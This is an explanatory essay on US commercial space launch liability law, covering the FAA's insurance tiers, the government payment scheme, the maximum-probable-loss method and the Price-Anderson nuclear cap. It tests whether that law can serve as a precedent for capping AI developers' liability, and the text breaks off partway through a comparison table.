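# US commercial launch liability law as a precedent for capping AI developers' liability

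## How US law divides the cost of a launch accident

A company that launches rockets commercially in the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To get one, it must insure itself against harm to people not involved in the launch, up to an amount that the FAA sets. The federal government may pay claims above that amount, up to a second limit. Congress created this division of costs in 1988 and has renewed the government's part many times.

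Congress limited the insurance that a launch company must buy and the amount that the government may pay. Losses above both amounts stay with the launch company, according to *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Launch law therefore does not cap what the company owes, though it can look as if it does. That apparent cap makes the law appealing as a model for artificial intelligence (AI), because a company that trains AI models might one day cause losses larger than any insurer would cover and larger than the company could pay.

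### The legal terms

If a rocket fails after lift-off and debris falls on a warehouse, the warehouse owner is a third party, meaning someone harmed by a launch they took no part in. Third parties do not include the business whose satellite was on board, the launch company's contractors, crew and passengers, or the government bodies that took part. Most of these participants sign reciprocal waivers, in which they give up claims against each other and bear their own losses.

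The warehouse owner would normally sue in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for harm outside any contract. Tort law has two main standards. Under negligence, the owner must show that the launch company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by ignoring a known fault in the system that destroys a straying rocket, and that this failure caused the damage. Under strict liability, the owner need only show that the launch caused the damage, however careful the company was. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully, the standard example being blasting with explosives.

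A liability insurer charges a fee, called the premium, and pays the claims that the policy covers, up to the policy's limit. GAO found that the premium for launches has been about 1 percent of the amount of cover, or roughly $1 million for a $100 million policy. The limit applies only to the insurer, so if a court awards the warehouse owner more than the policy covers, the launch company still owes the difference.

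An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay claims that another party owes. In launch law, the government promises to pay claims that the launch company owes. A liability cap is a legal limit on what a victim can recover from the responsible party, so it can reduce the victim's compensation, whereas insurance and indemnity change who pays it.

### From the 1984 Act to the 2028 expiry date

The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 put the Department of Transportation in charge of licensing commercial launches, which it does through an office of the FAA. From the start, Congress has told the department both to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches and to protect public safety, property, national security and foreign policy interests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

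Congress introduced cost sharing four years later, in the Commercial Space Launch Act Amendments of 1988. It acted partly because treaties make the United States liable to other countries for damage from launches. According to GAO, Congress also wanted American launch companies to be able to compete, at as little cost to taxpayers as possible.

Congress has never made the government's part permanent. Lawmakers extended it nine times between 1999 and 2024, according to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, a copy of section 50915 of title 51 of the US Code updated in April 2026. Three extensions added only a year. In 2013 and 2014, Congress acted after the old expiration date had passed. The longest extension, in the *U.S. Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act* (2015), moved the date from the end of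 2016 to September 30, 2025.

The current expiry date is September 30, 2028. Congress set it in a defence bill, the *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* (2024), which became law on December 23, 2024. Jeff Foust reported in SpaceNews that month that the launch extension was part of one section in the bill's 1,813-page final text. An official printing of title 51 of the U.S. Code that predates the law shows the earlier 2025 date.

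Section 50915, the government's part of the scheme, applies to any licence for which the government receives a complete and valid application by September 30, 2028, so a launch after that day could still qualify if the company applied in time. The other parts have no end date. If Congress let section 50915 lapse, companies with new licences would still have to buy the insurance and sign the waivers, and they would have to cover any claims above the insurance themselves.

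### The three tiers

Lawyers and auditors describe the scheme as a stack of tiers, each of them a band of losses that belongs to one payer.

The bottom tier is the required insurance. For each licensed activity, the FAA estimates the maximum probable loss (MPL), the largest loss to outsiders that it reasonably expects from the launch. The company must hold insurance for that amount or otherwise show that it could pay. Under section 50914 of the U.S. Code, the requirement for third-party claims cannot exceed $500 million per launch, and the limit is lower if the world insurance market offers less at reasonable cost. The FAA has asked for much less than the maximum. Across the licences active in January 2012, GAO found requirements from about $23 million to $267 million, averaging about $99 million. A separate requirement, of at most $100 million, covers damage to government property.

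The government is responsible for the middle tier, which begins where the required insurance ends and covers another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. Inflation had raised that amount to about $2.7 billion by 2012. The government pays only if Congress provides the money, either in advance through an appropriation or afterwards by approving a plan for the particular accident. Before the government pays, the FAA's rule, eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, requires the company to notify the FAA promptly that claims exceed the insurance or probably will. The government may join in defending the lawsuit, and the FAA must approve any settlement that public money will pay for.

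Within 90 days of a court determination that liability may exceed the required insurance, the President must send Congress a compensation plan with the total value of the claims, the proposed sources of money and any legislation the plan needs. If the plan needs new money or legal authority, the Senate must take it up within 60 days of continuous session, under rules that limit debate and bar amendments to the resolution. Section 50915 lets the government's tier grow with inflation, but the clause that limits the plan for a single accident to $1.5 billion contains no reference to inflation.

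The middle tier has two exceptions. The government may not pay any part of a claim that results from the launch company's wilful misconduct. It may, however, pay claims from below the tier's usual starting point if the company's policy excludes a risk that insurers usually exclude. The FAA treats an exclusion as usual only when cover for that risk is not commercially available at reasonable rates.

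The top tier consists of any remaining costs and has no upper limit. GAO describes it as the launch company's responsibility. The company may buy extra insurance for it, but federal law does not require this.

The table applies the 2012 figures to three accidents of different sizes. It assumes the average required insurance of $99 million, a government limit of $2.7 billion, and no extra insurance.

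| Total of successful claims | Insurer pays | Government pays, if Congress provides the money | Launch company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | nothing | nothing |
| $1 billion | $99 million | $901 million | nothing |
| $3.5 billion | $99 million | $2.7 billion | $701 million |

The middle row shows how much the company gains. If a company with average insurance cover caused a billion dollars of damage and Congress paid the rest, the company would lose only its premium and any rise in the next one.

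### What a victim has to prove

All three tiers concern claims that have already succeeded. Section 50914 specifies what insurance the company must hold, and section 50915 specifies when the government may pay "a successful claim". Neither section gives the warehouse owner a right to sue or sets a standard of fault. In 2015 Congress added a rule that only federal courts may hear third-party claims for death, injury or property damage from a licensed launch. The owner must therefore sue in federal court, but the ground for the suit still has to come from ordinary tort law.

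A victim may therefore recover nothing, however large the fund is. If a court required proof of negligence and the owner could not supply it, the launch company, the insurer and the government would all owe nothing. If the court applied strict liability, the same owner would win with the same evidence. In both sections, Congress set the dollar amounts in detail but did not specify which standard applies.

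### The claims record

When GAO published its study in July 2012, no third-party claim from a commercial launch anywhere in the world had reached a government's tier of liability. FAA officials said that no FAA-licensed launch since 1989 had caused casualties or substantial property damage among third parties. This is partly because orbital rockets had flown over the ocean from sites away from dense cities.

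GAO's finding is old and dates from a time when the industry was tiny. American companies made no commercial launches in 2011, and their busiest year until then, 1998, had 17. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FAA counted about 676 licensed launches and reentries from 1989 through fiscal year 2023. Of these, 316 took place in the last five years of that period, including 113 in fiscal year 2023 alone. At least close to half of the total therefore came after GAO's review.

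GAO's finding does not describe the situation in 2026, and it cannot by itself rule out a claim since 2012 large enough to reach the government. Such a claim would be hard to overlook, though, because the Secretary of Transportation would have to report to Congress on the damage and the President might submit a compensation plan. The finding does show that for more than two decades after the scheme began, nobody had seen whether Congress would vote the money or how long victims would wait for it. Anyone who cites the scheme as a success over those years is describing a period when insurers collected premiums and the scheme never had to deal with a catastrophe.

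### The argument from launch law to AI

People looking for precedents for AI liability have more often turned to nuclear power law, and the argument from launch law is a reconstruction of what a supporter could say. It concerns developers, the companies that train AI models, rather than deployers, the companies and people who use them. Under the same arrangement, a developer would have to insure against harm to third parties up to an official estimate, the government may pay claims above that estimate, and the developer's own exposure would have some limit.

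The argument is an analogy, so a difference between rockets and AI models weakens it only if the launch scheme depends on the feature that differs. It doesn't matter, for example, that rockets burn fuel and models do not. It does matter that the FAA can tie each claim to one launch, because the insurance requirement and the government's limit both apply launch by launch. The version of the argument below includes the features it relies on.

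1. Launch law caps operators' liability, so Congress has already accepted the principle for a dangerous new industry. (GAO's account of the top tier contradicts this premise as it stands. A supporter would have to restate it as a claim about insurance and government payment.)
2. An official body can estimate the worst plausible loss before the activity begins. The FAA does so for launches, and the estimate fixes both how much a company must insure and where the government's share starts.
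3. The public has good reason to carry the losses above the insured amount, because it gains from the industry or would be answerable for the damage anyway.
4. Safety does not suffer when an operator expects someone else to pay for the largest accidents.
5. The claimants and the kinds of loss that the scheme covers are the ones that matter. For launches, these are third parties with claims for death, bodily injury, or property damage or loss.
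6. Harm comes from one identifiable event, soon after the activity, so that victims know whom to sue and insurers know which policy pays.
7. Therefore AI developers should have the same arrangement.

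## A cap on liability compared with a government promise to pay

US commercial launch law limits the insurance a company must buy and the amount the government may pay, but it does not limit what a victim may recover from the company. Only a limit on recovery is a liability cap. The argument for treating AI developers like launch companies therefore mistakenly assumes that launch law caps operators' liability.

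### Three kinds of limit

Under section 50914 of the U.S. Code, *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, a launch company "is not required to obtain insurance" worth more than $500 million against third-party claims from one launch. This limits only the insurance a company must buy, and a company that has bought the legal minimum still owes any damages above it. The FAA warns companies on its guidance page, *Financial Responsibility*, that maximum probable loss is an estimate, not the maximum possible loss, and that costs may exceed it.

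The limit in section 50915, $1.5 billion plus inflation, is a limit on public spending.

Congress has sometimes required insurance without promising a government payment. Besides licences, the FAA issues permits for reusable suborbital vehicles, which do not enter orbit. A permit holder must buy insurance under the same rules as a licence holder. But Section 50915 does not apply to permits, so the government pays nothing towards damage from a permitted flight that exceeds the insurance.

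Congress has capped liability outright for airlines that terrorists attack. Under section 44303 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, if the Secretary of Transportation certifies that an airline qualifies, the airline "shall not be liable for an amount that exceeds $100,000,000" to third parties, and the government is responsible for any liability above that amount. A cap on a company's liability therefore need not reduce what victims receive, provided that someone else covers the excess. The commercial launch provisions, sections 50914 and 50915, contain no comparable cap.

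Like GAO, the FAA reads the law as leaving losses above the government's tier with the launch company. The preamble to its main insurance rule, *Financial Responsibility Requirements for Licensed Launch Activities* (August 1998), explains the scheme with an example. A rocket breaks up in flight, debris hits a nearby community, and the residents sue both the launch company and the customer whose satellite was on board. The launch company's policy covers both defendants up to its limit, and the government may then pay up to its own limit. Above that, the FAA wrote, the two companies "would remain liable for judgments against them". *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems*, by Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, three lawyers in private practice, also assigns the top tier to the launch company.

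The first premise is therefore false as it stands.

### A regulation that reads like a cap

Someone defending the premise that the law caps a launch company's liability could cite the phrase "the licensee has no liability" in the FAA's rules. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, section 440.5(c)(4) uses the phrase in connection with claims above the government's tier, and section 440.17(c)(2)(i)(D) repeats it. Out of context, the phrase seems to mean that the company's liability stops there.

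Under the general rule in section 440.5(c), a company that has proved it is insured keeps "ultimate responsibility" for any liability, loss or damage that the United States sustains because of the launch. Four exceptions follow, each introduced by "except to the extent that". The fourth relieves the company of that responsibility on the condition, and to the extent, that it has no liability for third-party claims above the government's tier. This exception could apply if, for example, a court found that a contractor alone had caused the accident. It would not apply if the court found the launch company liable.

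The 1998 rulemaking supports this reading. The FAA paraphrased the exception as applying "in the event the licensee has no liability". Lockheed Martin, then one of three companies with launch licences, objected that a launch company could escape only by proving that it had no liability whatsoever. It feared joint and several liability, under which a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible parties, and complained that insurers might refuse to cover so open-ended a risk. The FAA kept the exception. It answered that the purpose was to ensure that the government's own liability was covered, and added that launch companies could share the cost with their partners by contract.

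Lockheed Martin objected that the burden was unfair, which would have made no sense if the clause had ended the company's liability. The clause is still poorly worded, and a launch company facing a ruinous judgment would have good reason to argue that it does end liability. As of GAO's 2012 study, no claim had reached the government's tier, so no accident had given a court occasion to settle the question.

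Even on the reading most generous to launch companies, neither section 440.5 nor section 440.17 caps what victims can recover, because both clauses concern what the company owes the United States. If debris from an American rocket damages a town in another country, and that country's government claims compensation from Washington under a treaty, section 440.5 governs whether the launch company must reimburse Washington. Section 440.17 is narrower. It covers a company that fails to get the required waivers from its contractors, and its promise to protect the government, among others, from the claims that result. Neither provision covers a warehouse owner's suit against the launch company for a burnt building.

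### The steps before the government pays

Suppose that the damage from an accident is far above the required insurance and that the victims have begun to sue.

Federal regulations require the launch company's notice to the FAA to state the nature, cause and amount of each claim and name anyone else who may have to pay. The Secretary of Transportation must investigate the damage and report to Congress. The government has a financial reason to use its right to help defend the lawsuits, because a larger judgment could cost taxpayers more.

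The FAA must approve any settlement that uses public money. Under section 50915, as published by PolicyRisk, the Secretary may also withhold a payment after certifying that the amount is unreasonable, but must treat an amount that a court has finally decided as reasonable. Victims who settle early therefore risk the government refusing to pay. Pursuing a final judgment avoids that risk but takes longer.

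The FAA prepares the compensation plan that the President sends to Congress. The 90-day deadline starts only after a court determination, so years of litigation could come first.

A Senate committee has 20 days to act on a resolution approving the plan. After that, any senator who favours the resolution may move to take it away from the committee, and the full Senate may debate it for no more than 10 hours. These rules prevent a minority of senators from blocking the plan by delay, but a majority can still vote it down. The House must also pass the joint resolution, and section 50915 sets no timetable for the House.

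### A promise that depends on a later vote

GAO explains that Congress would have to appropriate money before the federal government could be liable for these claims. Until then, section 50915 gives a victim no enforceable claim against the Treasury. The victim has a judgment against the launch company, which can reasonably expect the government to help pay it.

People in the launch industry usually call the arrangement indemnification, although the FAA noted in 1998 that the word does not appear in the statute. The agency also explained that it could not sign an indemnity itself because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal agencies to take on open-ended obligations that Congress has not funded, unless a statute clearly allows it. Congress has allowed it in other fields. Under Public Law 85-804, certain agencies may promise to indemnify national defence contractors against unusually hazardous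 or nuclear risks, without regard to the usual rules on appropriations, but launch companies have no such contract.

The FAA described the promise inconsistently. On claims by the employees and contractors of government contractors, it wrote that the Act "effectively obligates Congress to act to appropriate funds". Elsewhere in the same document, it gave the example of an injured government worker who wins $1 million from a launch company whose policy excludes the claim. It warned that Congress "may refuse to appropriate the funds", leaving the worker with a judgment against the company, and said a prudent company would insure against that possibility. The warning describes the law more accurately, because one Congress cannot force a later one to vote for spending. Congress is obligated only in the sense that it would face political pressure to pay after a disaster, and that pressure could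 be considerable.

Insurers seem to have relied on that pressure. According to Tolliver and colleagues, insurers had long assumed that the government would pay qualifying losses. The assumption may be right, but it was untested when GAO reviewed the record. China, France and Russia had made larger promises, which were also untested. GAO found that they put no limit on what they would pay above a launch company's insurance. As long as its government keeps that promise, a company in one of those countries has no top tier of losses to pay itself.

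The insurer's promise to pay victims roughly the first $100 million is much firmer than the American government's promise to pay the next billion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the required policy must pay from the first dollar of loss, unless the company has set aside money for a deductible. The insurer must still pay if the launch company goes bankrupt, breaches the policy's conditions or stops paying the premium.

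The government pays nothing for harm caused by wilful misconduct. When the FAA discussed the term in 1998, it cited *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France*, a federal appeals court decision about airline liability. The court required an intentional act, done either with knowledge that injury was likely or with reckless disregard of the consequences. Gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, is not enough. Under this definition, a launch company that overlooked an obvious fault could still receive government money, but one that knew of the fault and launched anyway probably could not.

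The statute and the FAA's regulation differ on whose misconduct rules out government payment. Section 50915 excludes harm from wilful misconduct "by the licensee or transferee", meaning the launch company or a company that has taken over its licence, while the regulation refers to misconduct "by the party seeking payment". The difference would matter if a launch company hid a known defect and victims sued both it and an innocent satellite owner. The satellite owner would be eligible for government money under the regulation but not under the statute, which prevails where the two conflict. The victims would keep their claims in either case, but they would have to collect from the companies.

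### The government's tier in 2026 dollars

GAO's figure of $2.7 billion for the government's tier dates from 2012. An estimate for 2026 is possible from the consumer price index, the federal government's main measure of what households pay for goods and services. The index stood at about 121 in January 1989 and about 325 in January 2026:

$1.5 billion × (325 ÷ 121) ≈ $4.0 billion

The estimate of the tier's current value is a calculation, not an official figure. Section 50915 refers only to "inflation" without naming an index, and published estimates use different methods. Tolliver and colleagues give about $3.06 billion for 2015, which is 13 percent more than GAO's figure for 2012, although consumer prices rose by only about 3 percent between those years. The tier was worth about $3.8 billion in early 2026 if GAO's figure is the right starting point, or about $4.2 billion if Tolliver and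 colleagues' figure is.

A larger uncertainty comes from the clause that limits a compensation plan for a single accident to $1.5 billion, with no mention of inflation. If Congress kept to that clause and had set no money aside in advance, the government would pay $1.5 billion instead of $4.0 billion. However, GAO and the FAA both describe the tier by its inflation-adjusted amount. Congress could resolve this by passing a new law after the accident, but the company would have no right to demand one.

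### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power has had a real cap since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, explains in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the law encouraged private investment by capping each plant owner's total liability. Some writers on AI have turned to nuclear law, including Tran (2026), who considers it alongside vaccine injury funds and other schemes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*.

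The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each nuclear plant site. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells this cover, describes the sum in *Insurance* as a lifetime limit for the site, so claims from different years draw on the same $500 million. A launch policy's limit, by contrast, applies separately to each occurrence.

The owners of all the large power reactors in the country provide the second layer. If the damage exceeds $500 million, they share the excess equally, through payments called retrospective premiums because they fall due only after an accident. The NRC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires owners of large power reactors to join this plan. The maximum payment is about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), and the plan covers 95 reactors.

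An accident that caused $2 billion of damage would use up the site's insurance and leave $1.5 billion for reactor owners to share. They would owe about $15.8 million for each of the 95 reactors. The shared layer would supply at most about $15 billion. The owners may also have to pay a surcharge of up to 5 percent, which would add roughly $750 million. With the site's insurance, the total comes to about $16.3 billion.

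The cap applies above that total, so the plant's owner owes nothing more. Tolliver and colleagues write that the Act allows the government to give plant owners unlimited indemnity above both layers, but this is hard to reconcile with the NRC's description of a ceiling. It also fits badly with the Act's history, because victims would have had little reason to challenge the ceiling in court if the government already owed them the rest.

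Reactor owners agree to pay for the nuclear layers before any accident, as a condition of their licences, and the money does not depend on a vote in Congress. Nuclear victims have a firm claim to a very large fund but no claim on the plant's owner beyond it. After a launch accident, victims can claim without limit against the company, but the government payment for the middle tier of claims is uncertain because Congress would have to approve it.

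The nuclear insurers have also had to pay claims. Tolliver and colleagues count 243 claims and $522 million in insured losses since 1957. The costliest accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, accounted for $71 million of those losses, well within what a single site's policy would cover today.

### How the Supreme Court upheld the nuclear cap

In the 1970s, Duke Power was building two nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. People who lived nearby joined an environmental group and a labour union in asking the courts to strike down the cap, which was then $560 million per accident. If damages reached that limit, the owners of the country's 63 private power reactors would have paid $315 million, private insurers $140 million and the federal government the remaining $105 million.

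The federal trial court agreed with the residents. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the trial court held that the cap violated the constitutional guarantee of due process because the amount had no rational relation to the losses an accident might cause, the Act tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety, and victims received nothing in exchange for giving up their full claims. The trial court also held that the Act violated equal protection by making the victims of nuclear accidents carry a burden for the benefit of society as a whole.

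The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which judges uphold unless Congress has acted arbitrarily or irrationally. Congress had wanted private companies to build nuclear plants, and companies had told it they would not do so while they faced unlimited liability. The Court accepted that any figure for the cap would have been somewhat arbitrary, but experts thought an accident costing more than $560 million extremely unlikely. Congress had also committed itself in the Act to take whatever action it judged necessary to protect the public if such an accident occurred.

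On safety, the Court pointed out that the cap left the licensing process as strict as before, and that a plant's owner would probably suffer heavy losses of its own in any serious accident.

The Court doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give victims something in exchange, but found that they had received a fair substitute. They had an assured fund, whereas an ordinary lawsuit might have ended with a bankrupt utility. Plant owners also had to give up important legal defences after a major accident, so victims would not need to prove negligence. The Court considered the cap rational for these reasons, and so saw no breach of equal protection in treating nuclear victims differently from other injured people. A law journal note of the same year, *Limitation on Compensation for Victims of Nuclear Accidents Upheld*, predicted that the decision would greatly affect the growth of the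 nuclear industry.

*Duke Power* is good authority that Congress may cap liability for a dangerous industry. Supporters of a cap for AI developers could cite it for that point without relying on launch law. The case is weaker support for the fairness of such a cap, because the Court asked only whether Congress had acted rationally, and because the nuclear cap came with benefits for victims. Launch law does not cap victims' claims, but it guarantees them no fund above the required insurance, and they must still prove fault where ordinary tort law requires it.

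### The same losses under launch law and under a cap

Suppose the FAA sets the maximum probable loss for a launch at $100 million and the company buys exactly that much insurance. Suppose also that all the claims succeed, nobody has committed wilful misconduct, the government's tier is $4.0 billion, and Congress votes to pay everything the law allows.

The table compares launch law with two possible caps. The first keeps the same insurance and government payment but ends the company's liability at $4.1 billion, where the government's tier ends. Many people would assume launch law works this way if they heard that it "caps liability". The second ends the company's liability at the insured amount and provides no government money.

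| Successful claims | Launch law | Cap at $4.1 billion, with government payment | Cap at $100 million, without government payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Insurer pays $60 million | Insurer pays $60 million | Insurer pays $60 million |
| $1 billion | Insurer pays $100 million, government $900 million | Insurer pays $100 million, government $900 million | Insurer pays $100 million, victims bear $900 million |
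| $6 billion | Insurer pays $100 million, government $4.0 billion, company owes $1.9 billion | Insurer pays $100 million, government $4.0 billion, victims bear $1.9 billion | Insurer pays $100 million, victims bear $5.9 billion |

The choice of law makes no difference for the $60 million accident. For the $1 billion accident, launch law and the higher cap give the same result, which depends on Congress. If Congress appropriated no money, the company would owe the $900 million under either one, because the claims would be below the cap.

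Launch law and the higher cap produce different results in the $6 billion accident. The company owes the last $1.9 billion under launch law, but the victims bear that loss under the higher cap. If Congress limited its payment to the $1.5 billion in the compensation plan clause, the company would owe $4.4 billion under launch law. Under the higher cap it would owe $2.5 billion, and the victims would still bear $1.9 billion.

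Victims can collect only what the launch company can pay. If the company had $300 million in assets and no extra insurance, victims of the $6 billion accident could collect at most $300 million of the $1.9 billion. They would lose the other $1.6 billion, much as they would under a cap. Bankruptcy would therefore already deny a small company's victims much of the money that a cap would. A cap makes the most difference when the company is rich enough to pay, because its victims would otherwise have collected the money.

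If Congress copied launch law for AI developers without changes, a developer that caused $6 billion of harm would still owe the final $1.9 billion, and would have to pay it if it had the money. Anyone who wants to spare the developer that payment is asking for more protection than launch companies have, and must explain why victims or taxpayers should bear the $1.9 billion instead.

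## How the insured amount is calculated, and whether it could be for AI

The argument for treating AI developers like launch companies depends on an official being able to estimate the worst plausible loss from an AI system, as the FAA does for each launch. The FAA's estimates are rough, and one of their main assumptions dates from 1988, but the estimates start from physical facts about where a rocket might break up, where the pieces would fall and how many people would be there. An official would have closely equivalent facts for a driverless car fleet but almost none for a general-purpose AI model.

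### Two probability thresholds

The MPL is the largest dollar loss from injuries and property damage that is "reasonably expected" from a launch. Under the regulation, eCFR's *§ 440.3 Definitions*, a loss to third parties counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. The threshold is one in 100,000 for losses to government personnel involved in the launch or to government property. In a 2017 report to Congress, the FAA said the thresholds differ because the government accepts more risk when it supports a launch than the uninvolved public does.

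If L is the total third-party loss from one launch, the MPL is roughly the amount m for which

P(L > m) = 1 in 10,000,000

To find it, the FAA runs a computer simulation of thousands of accidents, covering every foreseeable failure at each moment of the flight. For each accident, the program calculates where every fragment lands, whether it hits a person or a building, and how many casualties (deaths or serious injuries) result. Each simulated accident has a probability, and the FAA adds these up to get a curve, which it calls a risk profile, that gives the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.

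The numbers below are invented, but a risk profile has this form.

| Casualties | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 1 million |
| 20 | 1 in 10 million |
| 60 | 1 in 100 million |

For this launch, the FAA would base the required third-party insurance on 20 casualties. An accident with 60 casualties is possible, but the company does not have to carry enough insurance to cover it. If the people at risk were government personnel, the figure from the same curve would be one casualty.

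The FAA makes separate estimates for ground preparations and the flight. Under eCFR's *§ 440.7 Determination of maximum probable loss*, it has 90 days to produce an estimate after the company supplies the necessary information, and it must amend the estimate if new information before the end of the launch justifies a change. It generally leaves out toxic releases and distant blast damage because other safety rules deal with them.

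### Three million dollars per casualty

The FAA converts casualties into dollars in two steps, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018). It multiplies the number of casualties by $3 million, then adds 25 percent for property damage. For the launch with 20 casualties:

20 × $3 million = $60 million

$60 million + 25 percent = $75 million

The company would have to hold $75 million of third-party insurance. Until shortly before GAO's study, the FAA added 50 percent for property, which would have raised the requirement to $90 million.

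The $3 million figure comes from the first launch licence, in 1988. Juries at the time often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident, and officials tripled that to be cautious. The FAA has used the same figure ever since. Consumer prices have risen about 2.7-fold since January 1989, so an equivalent sum in early 2026 would be about $8 million.

A research institute that the FAA hired in 2015 recommended roughly doubling the $3 million figure. In 2021 officials told GAO that they had worked with an advisory committee and settled on $5 million, but the FAA did not adopt it. A different committee, which the FAA set up in 2023 with members mainly from the aerospace and aviation industries, wanted to keep $3 million. Its report, the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), cites an average of $5.2 million for deaths in small-aircraft and helicopter accidents and a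 federal disaster agency's value of $7.5 million for a life, but the committee thought neither was directly comparable to a launch. The Department of Transportation has its own, higher figure, which was $9.6 million in 2016. The FAA does not use it because it measures what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and courts award damages on other grounds.

The choice matters to taxpayers. Suppose the accident with 20 casualties happens and the successful claims come to $200 million.

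| Value per casualty | Required insurance | Insurer pays | Government pays, if Congress provides the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $75 million | $75 million | $125 million |
| $5 million | $125 million | $125 million | $75 million |
| $6 million | $150 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| $8 million | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |

Every row of the table assumes the same rocket and the same accident. The FAA told the 2024 committee that casualties, rather than property, determine about 80 percent of the third-party estimates for flights, so a higher value per casualty would raise most companies' insurance almost in proportion. Congress let the government's tier grow with prices, but the FAA kept its casualty value fixed, so inflation has reduced the insurance that each expected casualty adds to little more than a third of what it was in the late 1980s, in real terms.

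### Where one in ten million came from

The FAA explained its threshold in a 1996 proposed rule, which the 2024 committee quotes. At the federal sites where all launches then took place, the FAA put the chance of any third-party casualty at no more than about one in a million. If it had set the threshold at one in a million, the MPL would have been zero and companies would have needed no third-party insurance. The FAA did not think Congress had intended that, so it chose one in ten million, which was low enough to produce an insurance requirement.

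In other words, the FAA decided that companies should carry a meaningful amount of insurance and then picked a probability that would require it. The committee complained that the threshold had no basis in actuarial science and recommended one in a million instead. For the invented launch, that would reduce the relevant number of casualties from 20 to five and the required insurance from $75 million to $18.75 million. The FAA told the committee that under present conditions, companies would probably still need more than a negligible amount of insurance with the looser threshold.

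The committee's best evidence was that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 had injured no uninvolved member of the public. This record is reassuring about launches in general, but it is weak evidence about a one-in-ten-million event. If an event has not happened in 1,000 independent trials, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 3 in 1,000 per trial, which is 30,000 times the FAA's threshold. Nobody can check that threshold by waiting for more launches, because at the fiscal year 2023 rate of 113 licensed launches and reentries a year, an event with a one-in-ten-million chance each time would occur about once in 88,000 years.

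### GAO's criticisms and the FAA's replies

In 2012, GAO reported that insurers and disaster-modelling companies considered the FAA's method outdated. They objected to the $3 million figure and to the flat percentage for property. Modellers usually estimate damage to buildings first and then work out how many people it would hurt, whereas the FAA estimated casualties first and derived property damage from them. The FAA's approach can badly underestimate losses if a rocket hits something expensive and empty, such as a neighbouring launch pad. The FAA also relied on a single accident scenario, while insurers had long used catastrophe modelling, in which a computer simulates tens of thousands of events and compares them with a detailed database of property.

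FAA officials replied that their method was reasonable and cautious. They said they had tried alternatives that used actual property values near launch sites, and each had produced a lower estimate. They had not documented that work, so GAO could not check it. They also doubted that better data on casualties and property would make the result more accurate, because the accident probabilities were still rough estimates. A property database alone could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

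By April 2016 the FAA had replaced the single scenario with the simulations behind the risk profile. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017), the FAA's contractors found that the old casualty counts had probably been too high, although one modeller had told GAO in 2012 that they might be much too low. They also found that the property estimates were too high in some cases and too low in others, and that the figure of $3 million per casualty was probably too low. The FAA corrected the casualty counts and the property percentage, which tended to reduce the required insurance. It did not update the $3 million figure, the only correction that would have increased the requirement. Officials said they had more urgent work, such as reviewing licence applications. That may well be true, but the FAA's choices moved risk from companies to the government.

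In 2015, Congress ordered the FAA to check that its method did not expose the government to more cost than intended or make companies buy more insurance than necessary. In the 2018 study, GAO found that the FAA had not really done this. The FAA had not reconsidered the probability thresholds, its main way of dividing risk between companies and the government, because changing them would require a new regulation. It also had not calculated how the new method would affect premiums or the government's likely costs, and officials admitted they had only a general idea of what companies pay for insurance.

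By May 2026, according to GAO's records, the FAA had completed only one of the four recommendations from 2018, by choosing the more detailed of its two simulation programs for all launches. The recommendations on the thresholds, the direct costs and consultation with industry about the casualty value remained open. The FAA also refused the 2024 committee's request for full access to the contractor's reports on the simulation, which makes it harder for outsiders to assess the method themselves.

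### Starship's $500 million

The average insurance requirement was $99 million in January 2012, and later figures do not clearly show how it has changed. The requirements for five licences the FAA issued in 2016 averaged about $51 million and ranged from $10 million to $99 million. The new method may explain part of the drop, but five licences are too few to show a trend, and the 2024 committee said estimates were often around $100 million.

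Starship, the very large rocket that SpaceX is developing in Texas, is far outside this range. The FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) for Starship's third test flight required $48 million of insurance for work on the ground and $500 million for the flight. The $500 million requirement still applied to the ninth flight in 2025, according to Zafar's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval*. For suborbital tests of an earlier prototype, SpaceX needed $198 million for the flight and $300 million for pre-launch activities, according to Business Insurance's *SpaceX insurance skyrockets*.

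At $3 million per casualty plus 25 percent, $500 million corresponds to about 133 casualties. But $500 million is also the legal maximum, and the licence lists only the required insurance, so the FAA may have estimated a larger loss. If it did, the chance that losses from a Starship accident would exceed the insurance is higher than one in ten million, and the government's tier starts at $500 million because Congress set that limit. An AI developer with very large potential losses would probably be in the same position.

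### What the method needs

To run its simulation, the FAA needs to know how a failing rocket would behave, how likely each type of failure is, what debris it would create, where people are and how well buildings would protect them. More generally, the method depends on a defined activity, a map of who is exposed, failure probabilities and a bounded area of damage. The table compares a launch with three kinds of AI system. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time.

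| | Rocket launch | Driverless car fleet | Customer-service agent | Frontier model |
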